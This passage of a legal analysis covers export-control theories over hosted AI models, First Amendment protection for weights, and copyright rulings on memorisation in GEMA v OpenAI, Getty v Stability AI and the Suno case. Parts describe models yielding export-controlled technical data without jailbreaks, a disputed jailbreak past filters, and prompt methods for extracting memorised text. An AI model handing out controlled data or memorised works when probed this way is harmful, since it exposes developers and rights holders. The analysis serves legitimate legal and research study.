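Commerce's best reply is probably that users with access to a running model can eventually copy much of what makes its weights valuable by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities this way.

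That reply is less convincing because the deemed export rule excludes object code. A company in California can give a foreign colleague a complete compiled program without making a deemed export, even though an expert could work backwards from it to something like the source code. As Harvard Law Review points out, if sharing object code isn't a release despite that possibility, a chat shouldn't be one just because someone could use it for distillation. The chatbot user has even less access to the technology than the colleague, who at least has the file. Distillation also produces a new model with its own weights, so the original file still hasn't been transferred.

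But the object code argument works only for people inside the United States. Sending a compiled program to Canada is an ordinary export. For users abroad, the defence has to be that Anthropic sent them answers and not the model.

A newer provision of the EAR might help Commerce on this point. Since December 2024, the regulations have treated a software key, which lets a customer use a program, like the program it unlocks. Commerce could compare the credentials for a hosted model to such a key and argue that giving them to a customer abroad requires the same permission as sending the model. But the provision covers keys to software and hardware, so Commerce would have to call the model software. Doing so would weaken its case against foreign users inside the United States, because it would have to show that they were receiving source code. It is also unclear whether the provision was meant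 for programs that stay on the seller's server.

Harvard Law Review mentions another possible defence for Anthropic, which is that the EAR exclude widely disseminated software. The exclusion seems a poor fit for Fable, because the public could use the model but could not obtain a copy. It fits open-weight models better, and the House members asked in their letter whether any of those had similar capabilities.

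American law does restrict some remote services. Treasury sanctions against Russia cover certain cloud services, but they rest on a different statute, which exempts informational materials. The EAR restrict services that a provider knows will directly help with missiles in certain countries or with chemical or biological weapons, as BIS reminded the cloud company in 2009. Neither rule gives Commerce general power over foreign access to a model.

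#### When an answer is controlled technology

Under the third theory, the export is the model's answer, which reaches the user whether or not the model itself has moved. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers some answers. The EAR define technology by what the information is for, so instructions for making a controlled radar component count as technology whether an engineer or a chatbot wrote them.

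The Law Reform Institute tested this with models from four American developers, using a former government adviser's expertise in arms export rules. With ordinary questions and no jailbreaks, every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled technical data. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the test shows that the legal problem exists but gives little evidence of how useful the answers would be to an adversary.

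Just Security argues that the developer is the exporter in these cases, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil liability is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model. The exclusion for published information would cover answers that repeat what is already public, but not necessarily an answer that combines scattered facts into new instructions. A reply to one person is not a publication merely because anyone can use the model.

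This theory fits the wording of the regulations better than the other two when customers are abroad, but it requires a separate judgement about each answer the model gives. An expert may need hours to classify a piece of technical information, and whether sharing it requires a licence also depends on the recipient. Information that a company can freely give to a Canadian in Canada may need a licence if the recipient is a South African in the United States. A model cannot reliably determine a user's nationality or location, since users can lie about both.

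Lutnick's order named two models but did not list controlled answers or explain which listed items they would help someone develop or use. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. That defense would depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Even if the government was right about those facts, it would still have to justify banning routine legal drafting to prevent the export of attack code.

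### A bill to cover remote access

In January 2026, five months before the order, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips they were not allowed to buy.

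The bill counts against the order, since members of Congress would be unlikely to vote to give Commerce a power they thought it already had. But a court might give this little weight, because one chamber's view in 2026 is limited evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

The bill's definition is broad enough to cover hosted models. It applies when a foreign person uses a network to access a controlled item remotely, if the Commerce Secretary finds that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A Canadian sending prompts to a server in Virginia would fit this definition, and Commerce would not need to argue that a release had occurred. Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item under its jurisdiction and keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations.

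The Senate version specifically mentions training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive cyber operations. It was still before the Senate Banking Committee in March. Supporters were still promoting the bill in late June, as FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows, and Mayer Brown described it as pending on 30 June.

### A dropped lawsuit and an unpublished framework

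No court decided whether Commerce had the power it claimed. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers working from Canada. Legion asked the court to set the order aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute.

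Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", a strong claim given that the model had been on sale for three days. But its situation showed how an order aimed at foreigners could stop an American company from working. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers saying that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

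On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. Under it, developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. On the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos, OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

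At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the framework was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it. Even an untested legal theory can give Commerce leverage, because a developer that doubts the department's authority would have to keep its model offline while it argued the point in court, and may well prefer to cooperate.

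Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with other governments.

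## Whether publishing weights is protected speech

The 2025 export rule exempted published weights, so Commerce never had to defend a ban on publishing them. Such a ban would have to comply with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, told Commerce that March that the amendment might limit what the department could do about open models. No court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) wrote that it is an open legal question whether AI development is protected. Both sides of the debate argue mostly from three cases about encryption software.

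### Three cases about code

In the 1990s an American needed an export licence to post an encryption program on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised, as a paper, as source code (the text that programmers write) and as instructions in English. The State Department at first demanded a licence for all three, and Bernstein sued. When the President moved civilian encryption to the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers, Bernstein continued the case against that department.

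In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three appeal judges ruled for Bernstein. They found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was concerned only with what the code did, but the majority replied that expression doesn't lose its protection because it also has a function. The majority held the licensing scheme unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no deadline once an application reached the President, and did not have to defend their decisions in court. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool, since most people who want encryption code want to use it, not discuss it.

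The majority left open whether object code, the compiled form, is protected speech. Snuffle involved no object code, and nobody had offered evidence that cryptographers express ideas in it. Mark and Scher are therefore wrong to write that the court refused to protect object code.

The Ninth Circuit's opinion in Bernstein's case no longer has legal force because the court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges. The government then loosened its rules. According to Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court sent the case back in 2000, and Bernstein lost in 2003 for lack of standing. The trial judge had accepted the government's assurances that it would not enforce the new rules against research like Bernstein's. Rozenshtein, however, has written that the dispute ended in a settlement.

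Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. The Commerce Department allowed the export of a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said an electronic version could need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court considered the code's function relevant to a separate question, how much regulation to allow. Courts usually answer that question with intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to have an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, evidence that the harm is real, and a rule that doesn't restrict much more speech than it has to. The court sent the case back without applying this test because the department had amended its rules. Its ruling on source code is still binding in Ohio,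 Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, said that even object code can be speech, because a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel and experienced programmers can read some object code. But the court upheld an order against posting DeCSS, because the law behind the order targeted what the program did to a DVD. The judges compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan on it. They reasoned that a program can act at the click of a mouse, unlike a recipe, which a cook has to understand before anything happens. They upheld the order even though DeCSS was already widely available online. *Corley* is still binding in its circuit, and it is probably the closest precedent for weights, since the judges considered object code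 and approved a ban on publication.

### Weights as instructions to a machine

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that these cases don't extend to weights because people use weights mainly to make a computer do something, not to communicate with each other. The article compares the source code of a toy model with a list of weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't say what the numbers mean.

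Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech merely because researchers learn from them. He draws on the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it to someone. If that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech, because anything conveys information about itself.

Rozenshtein would protect code only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one, which is a stricter test than the precedents set. In *Junger*, the trial judge reasoned that the code's function overshadowed its expression, but the Sixth Circuit reversed. Under *Junger* and *Corley*, weights that convey something people can understand would get at least some protection, even if they are mainly functional. Rozenshtein's argument therefore depends on the claim that weights convey almost nothing.

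*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that model weights almost always fail a Supreme Court test for expressive conduct, because no human writes or can read them. The test requires that someone meant to convey a particular message and that the audience would probably understand it. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also concludes that sharing weights is conduct, not speech.

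Salib and colleagues were defending SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. It would have required developers to take precautions if they couldn't reasonably rule out that a very large model would help cause mass casualties, which probably meant not publishing the weights. They argue that the bill would survive a First Amendment challenge even if weights were partly expressive, because it restricted them for what they could do, as the court order restricted DeCSS. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. But they accept that California couldn't deliberately set impossible safety standards, or reject every developer's safety certificate without reading it.

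The factual part of this argument has weakened a little since 2024, now that GPT-6 Astra can write and read the weights of some small networks. However, the writer and the reader are both still machines, and no one can read a large model this way.

### Arguments for protection

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, starts from the opposite technical premise, that the inference code contains the instructions and the weights are data it works on. Paradis argues that a language model's weights encode an enormous body of speech that people selected, so restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Paradis limits the argument to language models and assumes that a protein-folding model would get only the protection of ordinary scientific data.

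Paradis doesn't think it matters that weights are unreadable. The marks on a CD are unreadable too, but the music is protected. *Corley*'s example of a novel written in ones and zeros supports this point. But a CD always plays the same music, which somebody wrote for others to hear, whereas a language model can generate arguments for either side of a question, depending on the prompt. Paradis concedes that models are much further from their sources than a compressed recording is, but finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference decisive.

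The argument is stronger when it relies on editorial judgement. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court treated a curated collection of other people's speech as expressive, even when algorithms do the curating. People also choose a model's training data. Paradis points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. Chinese officials review both training data and models' answers for political content, which suggests they also think the data shape a model's ideas.

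Choosing training data is probably expressive, but that alone doesn't show every restriction on the finished file needs strict scrutiny, because courts also ask why the government is restricting it. A ban on models that can help design a pathogen would treat the Fox model and the MSNBC model alike, whereas a ban on models that praise a foreign government would single out an idea and warrant strict scrutiny. Salib and colleagues agree that courts should strike down a law that forbids AI systems to criticise the government.

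EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argued after the June 2026 order that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns as the old encryption controls and are easy to abuse. It suggested that Commerce might have been punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans. Anthropic could make that argument without showing that weights are speech, because its public refusal was speech.

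Researchers might do better with a narrower claim than Paradis's. Bernstein had sworn statements from cryptographers that they exchange ideas in source code, and the government offered no evidence against them. Snuffle also couldn't encrypt anything until someone added a missing function. The closest equivalent would be a small network that a researcher edited to show how some mechanism works and published alongside a paper. Readers could compare the numbers before and after the edit, and the change would be part of the explanation. A textbook that prints b = −1.5 to explain the vault with two keys is obviously speech, although the same number could operate a real lock. It would be harder to call a 14 GB file speech when most people download it only to run it.

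Even a fairly generous definition of speech might leave out most weights. Post (2000), in *Encryption Source Code*, reports that Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, proposed covering every act in which a speaker intends "to produce understanding in a hearer" through the conventional meaning of what is said. That definition works well for programs, because programming languages have agreed meanings, but individual weights have no such meanings.

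Users may also have rights of their own. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its case for protecting chatbot answers largely on the public's right to receive information. Salib (2024) argues that a tool that helps people speak gets weaker protection than speech itself. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on sharing weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game merely because its object code isn't speech. But Rozenshtein notes that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That argument has been less convincing since the June 2026 order cut off everyone who used Fable and Mythos, because users with their own copies could have carried on.

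### How much the label decides

| If a court treats weights as | Closest comparison | What the government would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data that encode speech | A CD or an anthology | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule |
| Code with an expressive side | DeCSS | An important interest unrelated to ideas, evidence of harm and a reasonably limited rule |
| A working device | A padlock | Usually just a reasonable basis, unless the rule targets a message |

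Paradis separates weights from algorithms in the same way as Mark and Scher but reaches the opposite conclusion. Paradis would give the weights the strongest protection and leave the government freer to regulate the algorithms. Mark and Scher would protect the algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but not the weights. They disagree because Paradis looks at what a file contains, while Mark and Scher look at whether people communicate with it.

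A rule based on file type would also be easy to manipulate. It would be strange if weights lost protection because someone packaged them as an executable with llamafile. The judges in *Junger* and *Corley* asked whether people communicate through the code, and whether the government was regulating the communication or the function. The answers are the same whether or not the weights are packaged this way.

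On that approach, a court would probably uphold a ban on publishing a model if the government had good evidence that it could help someone build a biological weapon. A ban based only on training compute would be harder to defend. Under *Junger*, the government has to show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction will reduce it. A developer could object that similar weights are already online, but the defendants in *Corley* lost even though DeCSS was already online.

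Protection would also affect how the government could license publication. The *Bernstein* majority required firm deadlines and prompt court review when officials license expression, even if the officials have no interest in the ideas being expressed. Its opinion isn't binding, but it relied on Supreme Court decisions that are. Commerce would have trouble meeting those requirements if it used an open-ended letter, like the one it sent Anthropic, to stop a developer from publishing weights. Mark and Scher think a carefully designed approval system could meet them.

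### The exemption for informational materials

Congress has separately limited the government's power to restrict information through economic sanctions. The Berman Amendment to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute on which Treasury bases many of its sanctions, bars controls on "informational materials". If weights qualify, a developer or user could rely on the amendment without proving that the weights are speech under the Constitution.

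In its lawsuit over Fable, Legion LegalTech argued that models are informational materials, which the Berman Amendment exempts from control under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Harvard Law Review finds this arguable for both Fable and its answers, but notes that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have no equivalent exemption. Commerce had relied on the statute behind the EAR, not on IEEPA, so Legion would first have had to explain why the amendment applied. Legion dropped the case before a court could decide.

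The exemption seems to fit open-weight models better than hosted ones. The Harvard Law Review describes Treasury's version as covering materials that already exist. A published weight file exists before anyone downloads it, whereas a hosted model generates each answer on request.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese laboratories that release open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE. If Treasury used IEEPA, it could probably stop Americans from paying such a laboratory. To stop them from downloading the laboratory's weights, Treasury would have to get around the Berman Amendment, most likely by arguing that weights are a working tool and not information.

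## Whether a model is a copy of the works it was trained on

Copyright gives the owner of a song, a photograph or a book control over who may copy it. Developers copy works when they collect training data, and a model may copy them again when it answers a user. Courts have had to decide whether the weights also contain a copy.

Two courts seemed to disagree on this question in November 2025. On 4 November, the English High Court held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. On 11 November, a Munich court held that two of OpenAI's language models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs.

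### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The songs included "Atemlos", written by Kristina Bach, and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) deals separately with copies in the models and copies in the chatbot's answers.

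GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, with no access to web search. It returned recognisable lyrics, though not always whole songs. For "36 Grad" it gave the 25-word chorus word for word and followed it with an invented verse. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data.

OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the answers by trying prompts repeatedly and telling some of the chatbots that they were experts on lyrics. To show how far a user can steer a model, OpenAI gave one a riddle in 13 parts, with clues such as another word for "without breath" and the result of 6 times 6. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this example helped GEMA, because OpenAI had needed a clue for every word while GEMA's lawyers had supplied little more than a title. The judges also ruled out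 coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

They then had to decide whether memorisation, where a model can reproduce particular training material, counts as copying. Section 16 of the German Copyright Act implements an EU directive that covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", in whole or in part. German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if people can perceive the work from it, directly or with a device.

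The judges found that the values of the parameters fixed the lyrics, even if nobody could identify which parameters held a particular line. They compared the weights to an MP3, which discards part of the sound but is still a copy of the song, and to a progressive JPEG, which scatters the information about a picture through the file. OpenAI said its parameters only reflected patterns learned from the whole dataset. The judges replied that it didn't matter whether this was called learning or storing, as long as the lyrics could be retrieved. A user could make the lyrics perceptible on a screen by asking the chatbot a simple question.

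OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically for patterns and trends. LG München I accepted that the exception applies to AI training and covers the copies a developer makes while assembling a dataset. But the court held that it did not cover lyrics that stayed in the finished model, because those copies served no further analysis.

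The judges added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works. They did not need to decide this, since GEMA had not challenged the copies in the dataset. The rule is also awkward for developers, who can only measure memorisation properly once they have trained the model. OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes the appeal as still pending in August 2026.

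### Getty's case against Stable Diffusion

Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, admitted that its training data included pictures with Getty's watermarks, according to Carpmaels' *Getty v Stability AI*. But it had not trained the model in Britain, and British copyright law covers copying done there. Getty had also claimed primary infringement, which means making an unlawful copy, but dropped those claims in its closing submissions after hearing the witnesses. The judge, Joanna Smith, later recorded the withdrawal in her order so that nobody could suggest the court had decided them.

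Getty was left with secondary infringement, which covers people who import, possess in the course of business or distribute infringing copies. Under section 27 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom" would have infringed copyright. The rule stops people from having books or records pirated abroad and selling them in Britain.

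Getty read these words literally. Stability had copied photographs while making the weights, which would have been an infringement if it had happened in Britain. On that reading, the weights were an infringing copy whatever they contained. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty accepted that the weights did not store or reproduce any particular photograph.

Stability's first defence was that an "article" has to be a tangible object, and its models reached users over the internet. Wilkins (2025) explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* that the judge rejected this and held that an article can be intangible. The Act supports her reading, since it defines copying to include storing a work electronically. On Stability's reading, a disk of pirated photographs would be an infringing copy but a download of the same photographs would not. This part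 of the ruling would apply equally to ordinary software or a spreadsheet.

Stability won on its second defence, that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Exposure to Getty's photographs during training had changed the weights, but the judge found that the final weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). The photographs that Stability had stored on its computers during development were separate copies, and did not make the weights a copy.

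If an art student infringes copyright by photocopying pictures, studies them and then paints something new, few people would call the painting an infringing copy. On Getty's reading of section 27, it might be one. Getty can answer that the test in that section is how an article was made, and that the section does not mention what the article contains. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2025), the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, calling this a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

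### How much of the disagreement is about law

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the weights | OpenAI made copies in them | Stability imported and distributed an infringing copy |
| Did they store the works? | Disputed; the court found that they did | Getty conceded that they did not |
| Main evidence | Lyrics that came back after simple questions | The copying that took place during training |
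| Where it happened | Models on servers in Europe, including Germany | Training outside Britain |

Most of the conflict disappears if each court is given the other's facts. A claimant in Munich who accepted that the model stored none of its photographs would lose, because there would be no fixation. An English judge who saw a model output a chorus on request would not be bound by Getty's concession and could find that the model stored a copy. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decision in Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) makes the similar point that owners must prove a model contains their own work, not just that models generally memorise something.

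Getty's concession probably suited its legal theory, which would have covered all its photographs in the training data without proof that any could be extracted. Because of the concession, the parties did not dispute what image generators store, so the judgment is weak evidence on that question.

But some of the disagreement is about law. The English judge described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training, and contrasted this with storing a copy. The Munich judges thought a model could learn patterns and also store a copy. If later English judges treat her description as true of neural networks in general, they might reject a claim like GEMA's even when shown that the model outputs the lyrics.

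*Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025) reports Getty's argument on appeal that an infringing copy does not require an actual copy. If the Court of Appeal agrees, English law would become stricter than the Munich ruling, since weights could be an infringing copy even if nobody could extract a picture from them.

### Suno and the melody of "Atemlos"

In July 2026 the same Munich chamber decided a second case, against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. Suno had trained the model in the United States on recordings taken from YouTube. The case concerned six pieces of music, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and, again, "Atemlos".

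LG München I (2026) ordered Suno to stop storing the works in Germany "in the form of parameters or other data structures" (in translation). Suno is based in the United States, but copies of its model were stored on servers in Germany so that German users would get their songs faster. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* confirms that the judges again treated memorisation as reproduction and again refused to apply the exception for text and data mining.

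The evidence against Suno was more open to challenge than the evidence in the OpenAI case. GEMA's side entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, then listened for the original music in the songs Suno generated. It submitted the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 4 times for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA said the other attempts had also produced infringing songs and it had picked the most striking ones. Suno objected that the syllables and stresses of a lyric already dictate much of the rhythm and melody.

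Suno had a point, since the prompt contained part of the song and many attempts make a chance resemblance more likely. But lyrics don't determine a melody. People can sing "Amazing Grace" to the melody of "The House of the Rising Sun" without changing a syllable. If a prompt contains a song's lyrics but no notes, and the model returns the song's melody, the melody most likely came from the training data.

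### Measuring what a model has memorised

Both Munich cases relied on a small number of answers. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) measured memorisation more systematically, testing more than a dozen open-weight models on books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training.

The researchers cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. They then calculated how likely the model was, given the first 50 tokens of a passage, to continue with exactly the next 50. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token at each step, so the researchers could feed in the real text and multiply the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens. They did not have to generate thousands of answers and count the matches.

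They used a probability of one half as a main threshold for calling a passage memorised. This is a demanding standard, because small doubts multiply:

| Average probability per token | Chance of all 50 tokens in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.986 | About 50% |
| 0.95 | About 8% |
| 0.90 | About 0.5% |

(The averages are geometric means. The first is the fiftieth root of one half.)

By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book. An earlier Meta model of similar size, Llama 1 65B, had memorised only 4.4% of it. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books.

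Memorisation therefore has to be shown for each model and each work. J. K. Rowling would have a strong argument that Llama 3.1 70B contains much of the first Harry Potter book, while Kadrey would have a much weaker one about *Sandman Slim*, although both books are in Books3. A class action for every author in Books3 would face this problem from the start.

The 50% threshold is useful for research, but a court has no reason to adopt it. Suppose a model that had never seen a passage gave each correct token a probability of one in eight, which would be a good guess. Its chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵. A model that produces the passage once in 200 attempts has therefore almost certainly memorised it, even though that rate is far below the threshold.

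The measure can also miss copies that a court would recognise. A single changed comma prevents an exact match, but the Munich judges disregarded changes in punctuation. Fifty tokens are usually 35 to 40 English words, but the judges found that a 15-word passage from "Männer" was protected.

Outsiders can do this kind of test on an open-weight model because they can run it themselves and see every probability it assigns. With a closed model, they depend on what the provider reveals. The developer of an open-weight model may therefore be easier to sue successfully than the developer of a closed model that has memorised just as much.

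### Does the comparison with an MP3 hold up?

Suno told the court that its parameters did not have room for even 1% of the training data. This kind of arithmetic is persuasive. Suppose the developer of the 14 GB language model from the first section trained it on 10 trillion tokens of about 4 bytes each. The text would take up 40 terabytes, nearly 3,000 times as much space as the weights. Even if a very good compression program shrank the text to a tenth of its size, the weights could hold only about 0.35% of it, and that would leave no room for anything else the model had learned.

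So a model can't be a compressed copy of everything in its training data, but it could still contain the lyrics of the nine songs in the OpenAI case. They come to about 15 kilobytes, roughly a millionth of a 14 GB file. Suno also asked why its model would have kept these six works in particular. A plausible answer is that they are hits and so appear many times in the training data. In the OpenAI case, LG München I cited research suggesting that models tend to memorise such material.

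The comparison with compression is quite exact for a passage that a model has memorised. Compression programs save space by predicting what comes next and storing only the corrections. The number of bits needed is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the probability given to the text. If each token has a probability of one in eight, it takes 3 bits, so a passage of 50 tokens takes 150. If the model gives the whole passage a probability of one half, the passage takes only 1 bit, and the other 149 must be in the weights.

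By the same calculation, OpenAI's riddle was a poor example because its 13 clues contained most of the information in the answer, so the weights did not have to supply the lyrics. For any disputed output, a court could ask how much of the copyrighted work was in the user's prompt. GEMA's questions to OpenAI's chatbot contained only the title. The prompts in the Suno case contained the title, the lyrics and the genre, but not the melody.

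The comparison is weaker in other ways. An MP3 holds one song and can be deleted without affecting other songs, whereas a model's weights mix traces of many works with everything else the model has learned. An MP3 also plays the same song every time, while a chatbot may get the chorus right and make up the verse. GEMA attributed this variation to the random choice of tokens that follows the model's calculation. The Munich judges considered repeatability unnecessary in any case.

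These differences have little to do with whether a copy exists. They matter more for the remedy, because courts usually order the copy deleted on the assumption that this won't destroy everything stored with it.

### Luxembourg and the American courts

The EU's Court of Justice may have to settle how the directive applies to models. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian news publisher sued Google over the use of its articles for Gemini, and the Hungarian court referred questions about reproduction, making works available to the public and the exception for text and data mining. According to IRIS, the Munich judges said this case would clarify the law.

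The court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, was due to give an opinion in September 2026, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that the opinion suggests Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright. The opinion does not bind the court. Such liability also would not settle the status of the weights, because a model can give an infringing answer after looking up an article online, without having memorised any of it.

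American law defines a copy much as German courts do, as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, directly or with a machine. But the best-known American rulings were decided on fair use, a defence that can excuse copying, and largely did not address whether a model is a copy. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the judge assumed that the models kept compressed copies of the plaintiffs' books and still found the training to be fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), the evidence was that Llama could reproduce no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Meta also won on fair use, largely because the plaintiffs had not shown harm to the market for their books.

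In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a California judge in 2024 let a group of artists pursue the theory that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of their pictures. At that stage the judge had to decide only whether the theory was plausible, not whether it was right. Getty is also suing Stability in the United States, where it may not be bound by the concession it made in London.

In the Suno case, the Munich court applied American law to the training in the United States and decided that it was not fair use, as SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) reports. American courts don't have to follow that decision. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that only collecting societies can bring claims over foreign training before the Munich court, so most copyright owners can't bring such claims there themselves.

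### Passing on a file that contains a copy

If a model's weights contain a copy of a song's lyrics, copying the weights copies the lyrics. A website that hosts the file makes another copy, and so does every company that downloads it. Rounding the weights or fine-tuning the model would change the file but probably not remove the lyrics. The developer may own rights in the weights, but those rights would not give it permission to distribute someone else's lyrics.

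LG München I prohibited Suno from storing copies of the works in model weights on German territory. A provider of hosted access could avoid such an order by moving its servers out of Germany. But the court also prohibited Suno from communicating the works to the public in Germany by offering a model that contains them, or an application that uses such a model. The reasoning behind this second prohibition seems to apply even more clearly to an open-weight model, because the person who downloads it receives the copy itself.

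In England, how users access a model may matter more, because secondary infringement depends on what someone does with the infringing copy. Offering weights for download in Britain arguably distributes them there, whereas a provider that runs the model on servers abroad sends British users only the model's output. If Getty wins its appeal, open-weight developers could face liability that closed-weight developers avoid. But secondary infringement requires that the importer knew or had reason to believe that the article was an infringing copy.

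Under the Munich approach, a model can still contain a copy of a song even if a filter stops the chatbot from reciting it. The judges held that a copy exists even if retrieving it takes full access to the parameters. OpenAI told the court that current techniques could not remove a particular text from a model. The judges answered that OpenAI could buy a licence or train a new model. They refused it a six-month grace period because GEMA had sent its warning letter a year earlier and OpenAI had said that training a new model took about six months.

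They also found that OpenAI had been at least negligent. In 2021, researchers had shown that GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early models, could reproduce more than 600 passages from its training data, and OpenAI had helped them confirm it. Other developers will find it hard to claim that they did not expect memorisation.

German law also provides for the recall and destruction of infringing copies, unless this would be disproportionate. GEMA did not ask for either, and a recall would not reach every copy of published weights. A court applying this rule to a popular open-weight model would have to weigh the infringement of a few kilobytes of lyrics against the loss of a 14 GB file that thousands of businesses might be using for unrelated purposes.

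## Whether anyone can own weights as a program, a database or a secret

If a weight file contains song lyrics, the songwriters have rights in that part of it. The rest is billions of numbers that a developer paid to produce and a competitor can copy in minutes. In March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for the developer in one of the first disputes about such copying, relying on unfair competition law, not copyright.

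### Douyin's comic filter

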